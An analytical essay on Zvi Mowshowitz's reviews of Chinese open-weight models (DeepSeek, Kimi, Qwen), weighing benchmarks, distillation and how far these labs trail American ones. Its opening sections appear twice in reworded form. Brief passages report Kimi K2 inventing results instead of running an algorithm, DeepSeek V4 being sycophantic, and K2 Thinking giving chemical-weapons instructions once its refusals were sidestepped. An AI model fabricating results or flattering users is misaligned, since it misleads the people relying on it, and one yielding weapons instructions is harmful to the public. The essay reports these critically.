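# Zvi Mowshowitz on Chinese open-weight AI models since DeepSeek R1

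## Background: the DeepSeek releases and the lesson he drew from them

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on artificial intelligence and argues that advanced AI is an extreme risk. Since January 2025 he has reviewed the main models coming out of China. He starts with the company's claims in its announcement and technical paper, then turns to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. He prefers unusual private benchmarks because companies don't target them. Last, he asks people on Twitter what the model is like to use and publishes their replies, often at great length. From mid-2025, a good part of his case against DeepSeek's models is that hardly anyone replied.

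DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its models are open-weight, which means it publishes their weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can then download, run and modify the models, and DeepSeek can't take them back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models.

DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that V3's March 2025 version has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token. This makes the model much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

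R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had shown with o1 a few months earlier that this works. Mowshowitz described DeepSeek's method in his review that month, *On DeepSeek’s r1*. DeepSeek trained V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and correct formatting but did not grade the reasoning itself. The chains of thought grew longer as training went on. The first version's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a small set of worked examples and more rounds of training.

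At the time, he judged R1 to be "a notch below o1" in quality, and further behind the models OpenAI was about to release. But o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while R1 cost around $0.55 and $2.19, about one twenty-seventh as much.

### The DeepSeek moment

The reaction was out of proportion to a model slightly weaker than o1. DeepSeek's app reached the top of the App Store. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, lost 17% of its value in a day. *DeepSeek-V4* (Weijin, 2026) attributes the drop to R1. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

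That June, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025), Mowshowitz set out what he thought had happened. The training run for V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to five or six million dollars. The reasoning training added only $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. People compared the V3 figure with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Mowshowitz likens to saying that DeepSeek spent less on apples than OpenAI spent on food. He grants that DeepSeek also spent less on a fair comparison, but he doesn't say how much less. If the survey's figure of about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o is right, the saving was still large.

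The DeepSeek app was free and cleanly designed, and it showed the chain of thought, which o1 hid. DeepSeek was a fast follower, copying what a leader had already shown to work, so it had no secret to protect. Watching a model reason was new to first-time users, and Mowshowitz thinks the novelty made R1 look better than it was.

He also thinks DeepSeek was lucky in two ways. R1 came out just before a run of American releases, so people compared the labs at the moment most favorable to DeepSeek, and within two weeks the American lead was clear again. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also so new that a small amount of computing power still produced large gains, so a lab short of chips could keep up in January 2025 when it might not have a year later. DeepSeek also released the model as soon as it was usable, with little or no time spent on safety testing, which made it look less far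 behind than if it had waited.

The last factor was that three groups wanted to hear that China had caught up. They were enthusiasts for China, American hawks, who had the opposite reason, and a vocal camp that believes open models will beat closed ones.

I find most of this persuasive, though nobody can say how much each cause contributed, and Mowshowitz doesn't try.

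## Background: the DeepSeek releases and the lesson he drew from them

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on artificial intelligence and argues that advanced AI is an extreme risk. Since January 2025 he has reviewed the main models coming out of China. His reviews start with what the company claims in its announcement and technical paper. He then looks at outside benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test problems, and favors the quirky ones because companies don't target them. Last, he asks people online what the model is like to use and publishes their replies, often at great length. From mid-2025, a good part of his case against DeepSeek's models is that hardly anyone answered these questions.

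DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its models are open-weight, meaning that it publishes their parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can then download a model, run it and modify it, and DeepSeek can't take it back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access to the models.

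DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that V3's March 2025 version has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token. This makes the model much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

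R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had shown with o1 a few months earlier that this works. Mowshowitz described DeepSeek's training method in his review that month, *On DeepSeek’s r1*. DeepSeek started with V3 and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and correct formatting but did not grade the reasoning itself, and the chains of thought grew longer during training. The first version's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a small set of worked examples and further rounds of training.

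Mowshowitz judged at the time that R1 was "a notch below o1" in quality and further behind the models OpenAI was about to release. But R1 cost around $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of o1's prices of $15 and $60.

### The DeepSeek moment

The reaction to R1 was out of proportion to a model slightly weaker than o1. DeepSeek's app went to the top of the App Store. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value in a day, which Weijin (2026) attributes to R1 in *DeepSeek-V4*. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

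In June 2025, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Mowshowitz set out what he thought had happened, starting with the cost. According to the survey, training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which cost five to six million dollars. People compared figures like that with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Mowshowitz likens to saying that DeepSeek spent less on apples than OpenAI spent on food. (Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the added cost of the reasoning training at only $294,000.) He grants that DeepSeek also spent less on a fair comparison, but doesn't say how much less. The survey puts OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $100 million, and if that is right, the saving was still large.

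DeepSeek's app was free, had a clean design, and showed the chain of thought, which o1 hid. DeepSeek was quickly copying what a leader had already shown to work, so it had no secret to protect. Watching a model reason was new to first-time users, and Mowshowitz thinks the novelty made R1 look better than it was.

He also thinks DeepSeek was lucky in two ways. R1 came out just before a run of American releases, so people compared it with its rivals when the comparison most favored DeepSeek, and within two weeks the American lead was clear again. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also so new that a small amount of computing power still produced large gains, so a lab short of chips could keep up in January 2025 in a way it might not a year later. DeepSeek also released the model as soon as it was usable, without much regard for safety testing, which made it look less far behind than if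 it had waited.

The last factor was that several groups wanted to hear that China had caught up. Enthusiasts for China did, American hawks did for the opposite reason, and so did a vocal camp that believes open models will beat closed ones.

Most of this is persuasive, though Mowshowitz doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed, and nobody can say. He also raises the possibility, without evidence, that the stock market fell because of insider trading ahead of Trump policy announcements.

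In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, from December 2025, Mowshowitz estimated that DeepSeek was "likely about eight" months behind, much less than earlier estimates and much more than people were saying during the panic. He shows no calculation, but the figure must be a judgment about the labs overall, since R1 followed o1 by only a few months. He confirms this in *On Kimi K3*, a review from July 2026, where he says that DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind but had matched some key aspects sooner by fast following.

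### R1-0528 and the two measures of lag

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, at the end of May 2025. The company reported a score of 81% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, got 76%, give or take two points. Mowshowitz sided with Epoch, reasoning that a company chooses which results to show and may not test under fair conditions.

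The coding result was worse. Epoch measured a score of 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-engineering tasks, well below the score of Anthropic's Claude 4. The model edited files competently but often submitted its fix without checking it.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, estimated from scores like these that DeepSeek was about five months behind the best American model on GPQA Diamond, four on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark called MATH, and eleven on SWE-bench Verified. The four-month gap should count for little, because R1-0528 scored 97% on that test and OpenAI's o3 scored 98%, which is too close to the maximum to show a real difference. SWE-bench Verified is closer to work that people pay for, but coding scores depend on the scaffold, the software through which a model opens files and runs commands. Epoch used a standard scaffold. A developer called xjdr, who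 used a more elaborate one, found the model overly thorough if anything, and mostly interchangeable with Google's and Anthropic's best.

Mowshowitz relied more on the lack of public excitement. If an open model this cheap were really at the frontier, he argued, people would be shouting about it. The argument has some force for DeepSeek, which had drawn worldwide attention four months earlier. But in the same piece he complained that almost nobody had tested the model properly, and wondered whether people were underreacting. The lack of excitement is weak evidence if so few people had tested the model.

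He also pointed out that Nvidia's stock rose about 4% when the new model appeared, and quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who took this as refuting the idea that R1 alone had caused January's crash. Neither of them shows why the stock rose, and a one-day rise is no better as evidence of the new model's importance than January's one-day fall was of R1's.

In the piece, Mowshowitz distinguished between how long ago American labs had a model as good as the one DeepSeek had just released and how long DeepSeek would need to push the frontier itself. He guessed that DeepSeek might be matching what others had four to eight months before, while being twelve or more months from being able to push the frontier. The two gaps differ if DeepSeek relies on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation gets a lab most of the way to the leader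 cheaply, but it doesn't help the lab pass the leader, because it then has no stronger model to copy.

In mid-2025, the evidence that DeepSeek had distilled other companies' models was mostly about style. Users noticed that R1-0528 wrote like Google's Gemini, whereas the earlier R1 had written like OpenAI's GPT-4o. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator and probably DeepSeek's most devoted advocate in English, thought the claim was sound because Gemini's reasoning had been open for anyone to collect. He thought distillation explained some of the improvement but not all. Mowshowitz was inclined to believe the claim because even Teortaxes did.

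DeepSeek had explicitly denied the charge about the original R1. Its researchers addressed it again in September 2025, in documents accompanying the peer-reviewed R1 paper in *Nature*. Scientific American reported that they said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. That statement does not rule out that some of those outputs were in the training data.

More serious accusations came in 2026. According to *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, a newsletter article, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to US lawmakers. This is much better evidence than a resemblance in prose style. Still, the accusations come from competitors, the totals cover three companies together, and fake accounts on Claude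 don't show how DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek probably distils, but nobody outside the company knows how much it depends on distilling, which is what would decide between four months and twelve.

### V3.1, V3.2 and "usemaxxing"

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, after trouble with Huawei's chips had delayed its larger, widely awaited successor. DeepSeek claimed a score of 66 on SWE-bench, which would have been very strong, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave V3.1 a 60 against R1's 59. In *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*, Mowshowitz reported that he had polled his followers and that well over 90% of respondents only wanted to see the results. He assumed V3.1 was a small upgrade and moved on, adding that small upgrades are fine and no reason to write off a lab.

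V3.2, released in December, was a harder case for him. DeepSeek claimed that the model performed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 and that a variant called Speciale achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This time a fair number of outsiders agreed. Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* put the model at the level of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. TechTalks' *What makes DeepSeek-V3.2 so efficient?* (2025) reported that it ranked fifth on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.48 per million output tokens. Speciale tied Gemini 3 Pro for the top score on one mathematics benchmark.

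Mowshowitz accepted that the good scores were probably real, especially in mathematics, but he complained that the model was slow to use. V3.2 produced 30 to 40 tokens a second. On one user's benchmark, it produced about 20,000 tokens per answer, or roughly ten minutes of waiting, and Speciale produced 47,000. People who used AI for coding or chat had little reason to put up with the wait, and again he got almost no reactions when he asked for them. He was much angrier about safety. He found no safety testing in the paper, and no explanation of why DeepSeek thought none was necessary, even though nobody can undo the release. He wrote that he had known DeepSeek was an irresponsible lab, but not that it was "this irresponsible."

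Teortaxes argued that V3.2 seemed behind in practice because the big American labs had "usemaxxed" their models, working on coding and other common jobs until the models did them smoothly. The term plays on "benchmaxxing," which means shaping a model to do well on known tests so that its scores overstate its ability. DeepSeek hadn't usemaxxed V3.2, mostly because it lacked computing power. On this view, V3.2 was about as smart as its American rivals underneath and lacked only polish, a fairly trivial matter. Teortaxes added that Speciale's best results were beyond what distillation can reach, which, if true, also undercuts the twelve-month estimate.

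Mowshowitz loved the word "usemaxxed" and conceded part of the argument. He wrote that a lab could plausibly skip the polishing and end up with a model that was fundamentally as capable but took more work to use. If V3.2 was roughly at GPT-5's level, its core abilities might be only a few months behind. But he wants usemaxxed models because he wants to use them, and being close in raw ability is different from being close in practice or being able to lead. He didn't address the point about distillation.

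This concession is bigger than he makes it sound. Although someone deciding which model to pay for can ignore unpolished ability, it matters to anyone worried about what strangers might do with published weights, because the strangers can do the polishing themselves.

### V4

The successor finally came out in late April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and can take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek's announcement claimed "performance rivaling the world's top closed-source models," but its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts V4-Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of world knowledge. ChinaTalk wrote in *DeepSeek V4* (2026) that the gap felt larger.

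In *AI 166 Google Sells Out*, his newsletter for that week, Mowshowitz asked whether DeepSeek was back in the game and answered "No." He wrote that V4 was a fine piece of efficient engineering, but neither a frontier model nor another DeepSeek moment. He had only a handful of user reactions to go on, and two of those were mainly about how sycophantic the model was.

A much better test appeared days later. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran V4-Pro through nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance, and put the lag at about eight months. By DeepSeek's own numbers V4 belonged with models about two months old. By CAISI's it performed like GPT-5, from the previous summer. The choice of tests explains most of the difference:

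| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, non-public (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

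V4 nearly keeps up on the well-known public tests in the top three rows, but falls far behind on the bottom three, which are not in DeepSeek's report. To get a single score for each model, CAISI used a statistical model from school testing, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the solver's ability and the task's difficulty. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4's odds on a given task. CAISI is an American agency with an obvious stake in the result, but it didn't pick the tests after seeing the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running V4 properly.

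Teortaxes still called V4 "an absurd triumph of the will and engineering" and thought that with 50,000 more Nvidia chips, DeepSeek could match the best American models in four to nine months. Mowshowitz doubted that computing power was all DeepSeek lacked. He said that it specializes in efficiency, that it has had a long time to show more, and that a lab with so much money and political goodwill behind it would have bought the chips if that were all it took to be great.

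That last argument is weak. He says in the same piece that export controls are having an effect, and a lab can't simply buy chips that the US government won't let it have. It's also unclear whether the company had the money. ChinaTalk, drawing on the Chinese tech outlet 36Kr, reports that the company put off work on images and video because it lacked computing power and cash, and that it only opened itself to outside investors that April.

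Some later evidence supports Teortaxes's view. At the end of July, DeepSeek released a retrained version of V4-Flash, a smaller model than V4-Pro. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that it scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 40 for the April version and ahead of V4-Pro's 44, with broad gains on agentic tasks, which a model carries out in many steps. A ten-point gain from more training suggests that the April version fell well short of what the model could do. However, the gain only brought V4-Flash level with Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models.

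## Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and Qwen

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with about 200 people, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Moonshot enlarged DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design to 1 trillion parameters, of which K2 uses 32 billion for each token. K2 was not a reasoning model. It cost $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

The new part was the optimizer, the procedure that decides how much to change each parameter after each batch of training text. Moonshot used a version of Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once and keeps a few directions from dominating the change. Muon had worked on small models, but some people claimed it would become unstable on large ones. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike, a sudden jump in error that can ruin a run. In *Kimi K2*, Mowshowitz thought this had answered the doubters.

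Mowshowitz called K2 "plausibly the best model for creative writing, outright," but said it wasn't a frontier model overall and wasn't meant to be one. He hadn't had time to use it himself, so he relied on other people's tests.

Those tests supported his view of K2's writing. K2 narrowly beat OpenAI's o3 for first place on EQ-Bench 3, which tests emotional intelligence, and also led a companion test of creative writing. Lech Mazur, who runs a set of unusual benchmarks, also ranked its short stories first, but complained that the characters mostly served the theme and the endings were too neat. On Mazur's other tests, K2 hallucinated a lot, was weak at word puzzles, and did terribly in a game of social skill where players eliminate one another. One user caught it inventing results instead of running an algorithm.

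Mowshowitz suspected that some of K2's appeal was novelty. He thought readers tire of any writer once they see the patterns, and because the American models all sound alike, readers who tire of one tire of the others too. He had made a similar point about R1's visible reasoning.

He also warned against saying that a lab or country has "caught up" just because its new model is the best at something on release day. This is good advice because, with dozens of benchmarks in use, a model that is behind in general will still lead on a few, and its maker will put those in the announcement.

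Teortaxes, the DeepSeek advocate, observed that dozens of Western businesses could have built K2 but none had. Mowshowitz attributed this mainly to incentives. In China, a cheap open model is an obvious product for an AI company, and national prestige pushes everyone toward it. An American team able to build one would get a better valuation doing something else. The profit margin on an open model is usually zero, a top lab could overtake it at any time, and the engineers would get better offers.

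That explanation fits startups better than the big labs. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, the next month, and for a while it was the best open model.

### K2 Thinking

Mowshowitz had told readers in July to expect a reasoning version, and Moonshot released K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. It can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, such as web searches or runs of Python code, without human help. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) gave it 67 on the firm's index, one point behind GPT-5 and ahead of every other model.

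Mowshowitz thought K2 Thinking was a good model that would do worse in practice than its scores implied. He suspected that Moonshot was still targeting benchmarks in most areas other than creative writing. His main numerical evidence was the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions. Moonshot had announced 44.9%, but he had seen an outside source report 23.9%, and he cited the gap as an example of how far a company's figures can be from everyone else's.

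But both numbers match Moonshot's own. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives 44.9% as the score with search, Python and web browsing. The company's model card, which Hugging Face's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reproduces, also lists the score without tools:

| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only questions | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 23.9% | 26.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
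| With tools | 44.9% | 41.7% | 32.0% | 20.3% |

So the gap shows how much the tools help and isn't evidence that Moonshot inflated its score. The outside source may have been repeating Moonshot's figure. Praas and Sánchez (2025), for instance, noted in *Moonshot AI shows open source models keep improving* that Moonshot had reported the score they discussed. When Artificial Analysis ran the exam without tools, it got 22.3%, close to Moonshot's figure. Moonshot also blocked the model from visiting Hugging Face during the test, because the site might leak answers. With the site open, the model scored 51.3%, which Moonshot could have reported if it had wanted to inflate its result.

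CAISI's tests of K2 Thinking are better evidence for Mowshowitz's forecast. Moonshot reported 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, while CAISI measured 56.2%. Most of that drop comes from the test setup, since GPT-5 also fell, from OpenAI's 74.9% to 63.0%. But K2 Thinking fell further, so it trailed GPT-5 by 6.8 points instead of 3.6. On Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 74%. On GPQA Diamond, where the model just answers questions, CAISI's 83.8% nearly matched Moonshot's 84.5%. The weakness was therefore in long practical tasks, roughly where he expected it. Overall, CAISI found K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

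Another way to look for inflated scores is to compare a model's results on old and new versions of the same test. The AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, has new questions every year. People did slightly better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but Kimi K2's score fell from 69% to 57% in Artificial Analysis's tests. On average, seven Chinese models lost 21% of their 2024 score, and twelve Western models lost 10%.

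That pattern would appear if the Chinese labs had trained on the old questions, or if their models were worse at solving unfamiliar problems. But the evidence is thin. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Two other groups tested models on the same exams and found smaller differences, 19% against 16% in one case and almost none in the other, though both groups included many weak models.

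K2 Thinking also used 140 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, about twice as many as GPT-5 and the most the firm had recorded. It was still 2.5 times cheaper to run than GPT-5, but Moonshot's standard service produced only about eight tokens a second, and the faster service cost more than GPT-5.

### K2.5 and the WeirdML gap

Moonshot released K2.5 in late January 2026. According to the model card (Hugging Face, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026), Moonshot had continued K2's training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Its main new feature was a mode called agent swarm. During training, Moonshot gave the model too little time to finish a job one step at a time, so it had to learn to split the work among up to 100 sub-agents. Moonshot claimed this made it 4.5 times faster. One user who asked the swarm for a spreadsheet got about 800 cells of correct data, but each agent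 had defined the columns slightly differently.

In *Kimi K2.5*, Mowshowitz judged the model excellent for its price and the leader among open-weight models. Early reactions were unusually positive. One developer thought it could do almost 90% of what Claude Opus 4.5 could, but another tester said it felt a year behind the frontier.

K2.5 trailed the leaders by about four points on the well-known tests, scoring 77% against 81% on SWE-bench Verified and 88% against 92% on GPQA Diamond. Mowshowitz thought its result on WeirdML was "very telling." WeirdML is a small benchmark, run by Håvard Ihle, in which models write code to solve odd machine-learning problems. K2.5 scored 46%, compared with 64% for Claude Opus, 70% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5.2.

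K2.5's gap of 18 to 26 points on WeirdML can't be compared directly with its four-point gap on SWE-bench, because near the top of a test, a big difference in ability makes only a small difference in score. Comparing odds, the ratio of success to failure, corrects for some of this. The leader on SWE-bench had about 1.3 times K2.5's odds, while the three American models on WeirdML had between 2.1 and 3.0 times its odds. The gap on WeirdML is still clearly wider, although the conversion is rough because WeirdML averages accuracy instead of counting passes and failures.

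So K2.5 was relatively weak on a test that companies have little reason to train for. Benchmaxxing would produce that result, but so would usemaxxing, which Mowshowitz approves of. Moonshot may have neglected machine-learning research to concentrate on fixing bugs in ordinary software, which customers pay for and SWE-bench happens to measure. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing K2.5 on new, ordinary software problems. DeepSeek V4's poor showing on CAISI's private software test makes benchmaxxing more plausible for Chinese labs generally, but doesn't establish that Moonshot did it.

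On WeirdML, Moonshot's newer model improved much less than Anthropic's. K2 Thinking matched Claude Opus 4.1 in November, at about 42%. K2.5 scored three or four points higher than that, while Anthropic's newer Opus scored about 22 points higher.

K2.5's results on other unusual tests were less consistent. Nathan Labenz had previously seen a huge gap between American and Chinese models at transcribing a scanned document, but K2.5 matched Gemini 3 and fell just short of Opus 4.5. On AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and lets a model decline to answer, K2.5 scored -11, against +13 for Gemini 3 Pro and +10 for Opus 4.5.

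Users also noticed that K2.5 often identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's assistant, when they asked who it was without giving it a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model's name and role. Several people who knew both K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 well were sure that Moonshot had trained K2.5 on Opus 4.5's outputs. Mowshowitz saw no shame in this, but thought it worth noting.

The name alone doesn't prove much. One user found that K2.5 sometimes called itself GPT instead, and a model can pick up such names from chat transcripts on the web. EQ-Bench's comparison of writing styles put K2.5 closest to Grok and GLM-4.7, another Chinese model, and not to Claude. Anthropic's later complaint about fraudulent accounts, which named Moonshot, is stronger evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude. If it did, the training may have made the model worse for some users, because some people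 who had loved K2's strange voice complained that K2.5 had lost it.

### Qwen

Mowshowitz paid much less attention to Alibaba's Qwen models. When Qwen 3 came out in spring 2025, he gave it three sentences in his weekly newsletter, *AI #114*. He had seen one real-world assessment, which expressed disappointment. He wrote that firms like Alibaba often show impressive scores "and then we never hear about the model again," because in practice nobody would use it. Except for models from four labs he trusted, he now used benchmarks only to identify bad models, since he thought a good score showed little.

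Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thought far more of Qwen 3. In *Qwen 3* (2025), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called the release the new open standard and said it had "resoundingly dethroned" Meta's Llama as the default open model. He was judging the whole set of models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters and had licenses that let people build on them freely. Still, in limited trials the models seemed to him less robust than the best ones, and he worried that Alibaba's way of training the small ones would make them better at benchmarks than at anything else. He and Mowshowitz disagreed more about whether a model short of the frontier matters than about how good Qwen 3 was.

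The AIME comparison gives no support to the idea that Qwen 3's scores were inflated. Its large reasoning model dropped only two points between the 2024 and 2025 exams, less than most of the Western models. (It came out after the 2025 exam, so Alibaba could have trained on both sets of questions.)

METR, a research organization that measures how well AI works on its own, published results for two older Qwen models in June 2025. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023. That put it a year and a half behind, whereas METR found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models comparable to frontier models from late 2024. The Qwen estimate is imprecise, with a range of two to eleven minutes, and METR spent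 only about a day trying to get the best performance from each model. METR also didn't test Qwen 3, the model Mowshowitz dismissed, so the result supports a low opinion only of Alibaba's earlier work.

Alibaba already kept its top-tier Max models closed in 2025, and it became less open in 2026. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max were all closed, though Alibaba still gave away smaller models. In July the company previewed Qwen3.8 and claimed that it was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, but Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, pointed out that the company had shown no benchmarks. In August Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, this was the first Max model that anyone could download, though the open version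 handled only text.

The obvious explanation is that the closed models couldn't compete. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked eight labs by their best model that summer and put Alibaba last, with Qwen 3.7 Max. Moonshot was third with K3, whose weights it had promised to release, and it's hard to sell a closed model when a better one is about to be free. But in November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, and Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that it was keeping the weights closed again. Alibaba evidently thinks keeping its best models closed might work now, even if it failed before.

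### Silence as evidence

Mowshowitz's remark that we never hear about such models again was a prediction about use, and it was badly wrong for Qwen. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reported Hugging Face figures showing more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The article appeared in Chinese state media, but the figures come from an American company. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but they would have to overstate Qwen's lead enormously for the prediction to be right.

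Much of this use involves small models. His followers have little reason to discuss them, because they mostly want the best model available and are willing to pay for it. Small models suit developers who want something to customize or run on a laptop, and they have also become very good. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called that model "truly astonishing" because, with 27 billion parameters, it scored within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

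People can also be silent about a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) quotes Lambert as saying that many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek simply because they are Chinese. Employees at those companies can't report on how the models perform at work.

Silence was a more reliable signal for Moonshot's models. Mowshowitz saw little excitement about K2 Thinking and took that as a bad sign. Willison (2025) described the release-day buzz as very positive in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, so the reaction people saw depended on whom they followed. But according to CAISI, a month after release K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. The comparison with gpt-oss is a little unfair because K2 Thinking is far too large for most people's computers. R1 was also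 huge, but it had been front-page news. Even so, the figures fit the lack of excitement Mowshowitz saw.

Mowshowitz saw K2.5 as different, calling it "potentially a big deal" in *AI #153* before he reviewed it. One coding service said that all of its suppliers were overloaded and had asked it to scale down. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool and whose business depends on good coding models, launched its own model, Composer 2. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that K2.5 was the foundation. That doesn't mean K2.5 was as good as Opus out of the box, since Cursor was free to improve it, but a poll of people chatting with the original model would miss this kind of use.

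Mowshowitz found no sign that Moonshot had thought about catastrophic risks from K2.5 at all. But there had been no serious incident and hardly anyone seemed worried, and he took this as a sign that the model couldn't be all that capable. "Or at least, that's what I am hoping," he added. It's a poor argument, because people may not worry even when a model seems dangerous. His own coverage of K2 Thinking included David Manheim's report that the earlier model would give detailed instructions for making chemical weapons after minimal effort to get around its refusals. Of the three replies Mowshowitz counted, two said this was good.

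## Kimi K3 and the size of the gap in 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at first only through its own apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2 and more than any earlier open-weight model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its parameters in 896 blocks called experts, and it uses 16 of these for each token. Mowshowitz took this to mean that about 50 billion parameters (16/896 of the total) are active, or used for each token, but Moonshot's model card gives 104 billion. His estimate doesn't account for the parts used for every token, such as the attention layers and two extra experts.

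K3 therefore needs about twice as much computation per token as he thought, and more than three times as much as K2. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which was five or six times K2's price and only modestly cheaper than Claude Opus or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Moonshot conceded in its launch post that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models," meaning Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" among K3's limitations.

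### The six-month estimate

In his July 20 review, Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. He thought the gap had never been smaller. He also thought K3 was further behind in pretraining, where a model learns from a huge amount of text, than in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

The six-month estimate comes most directly from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An unofficial early result put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. Mowshowitz counted that as six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This looks slightly too long, at least for Anthropic, because Opus 4.6 came out in February, a little over five months before K3.

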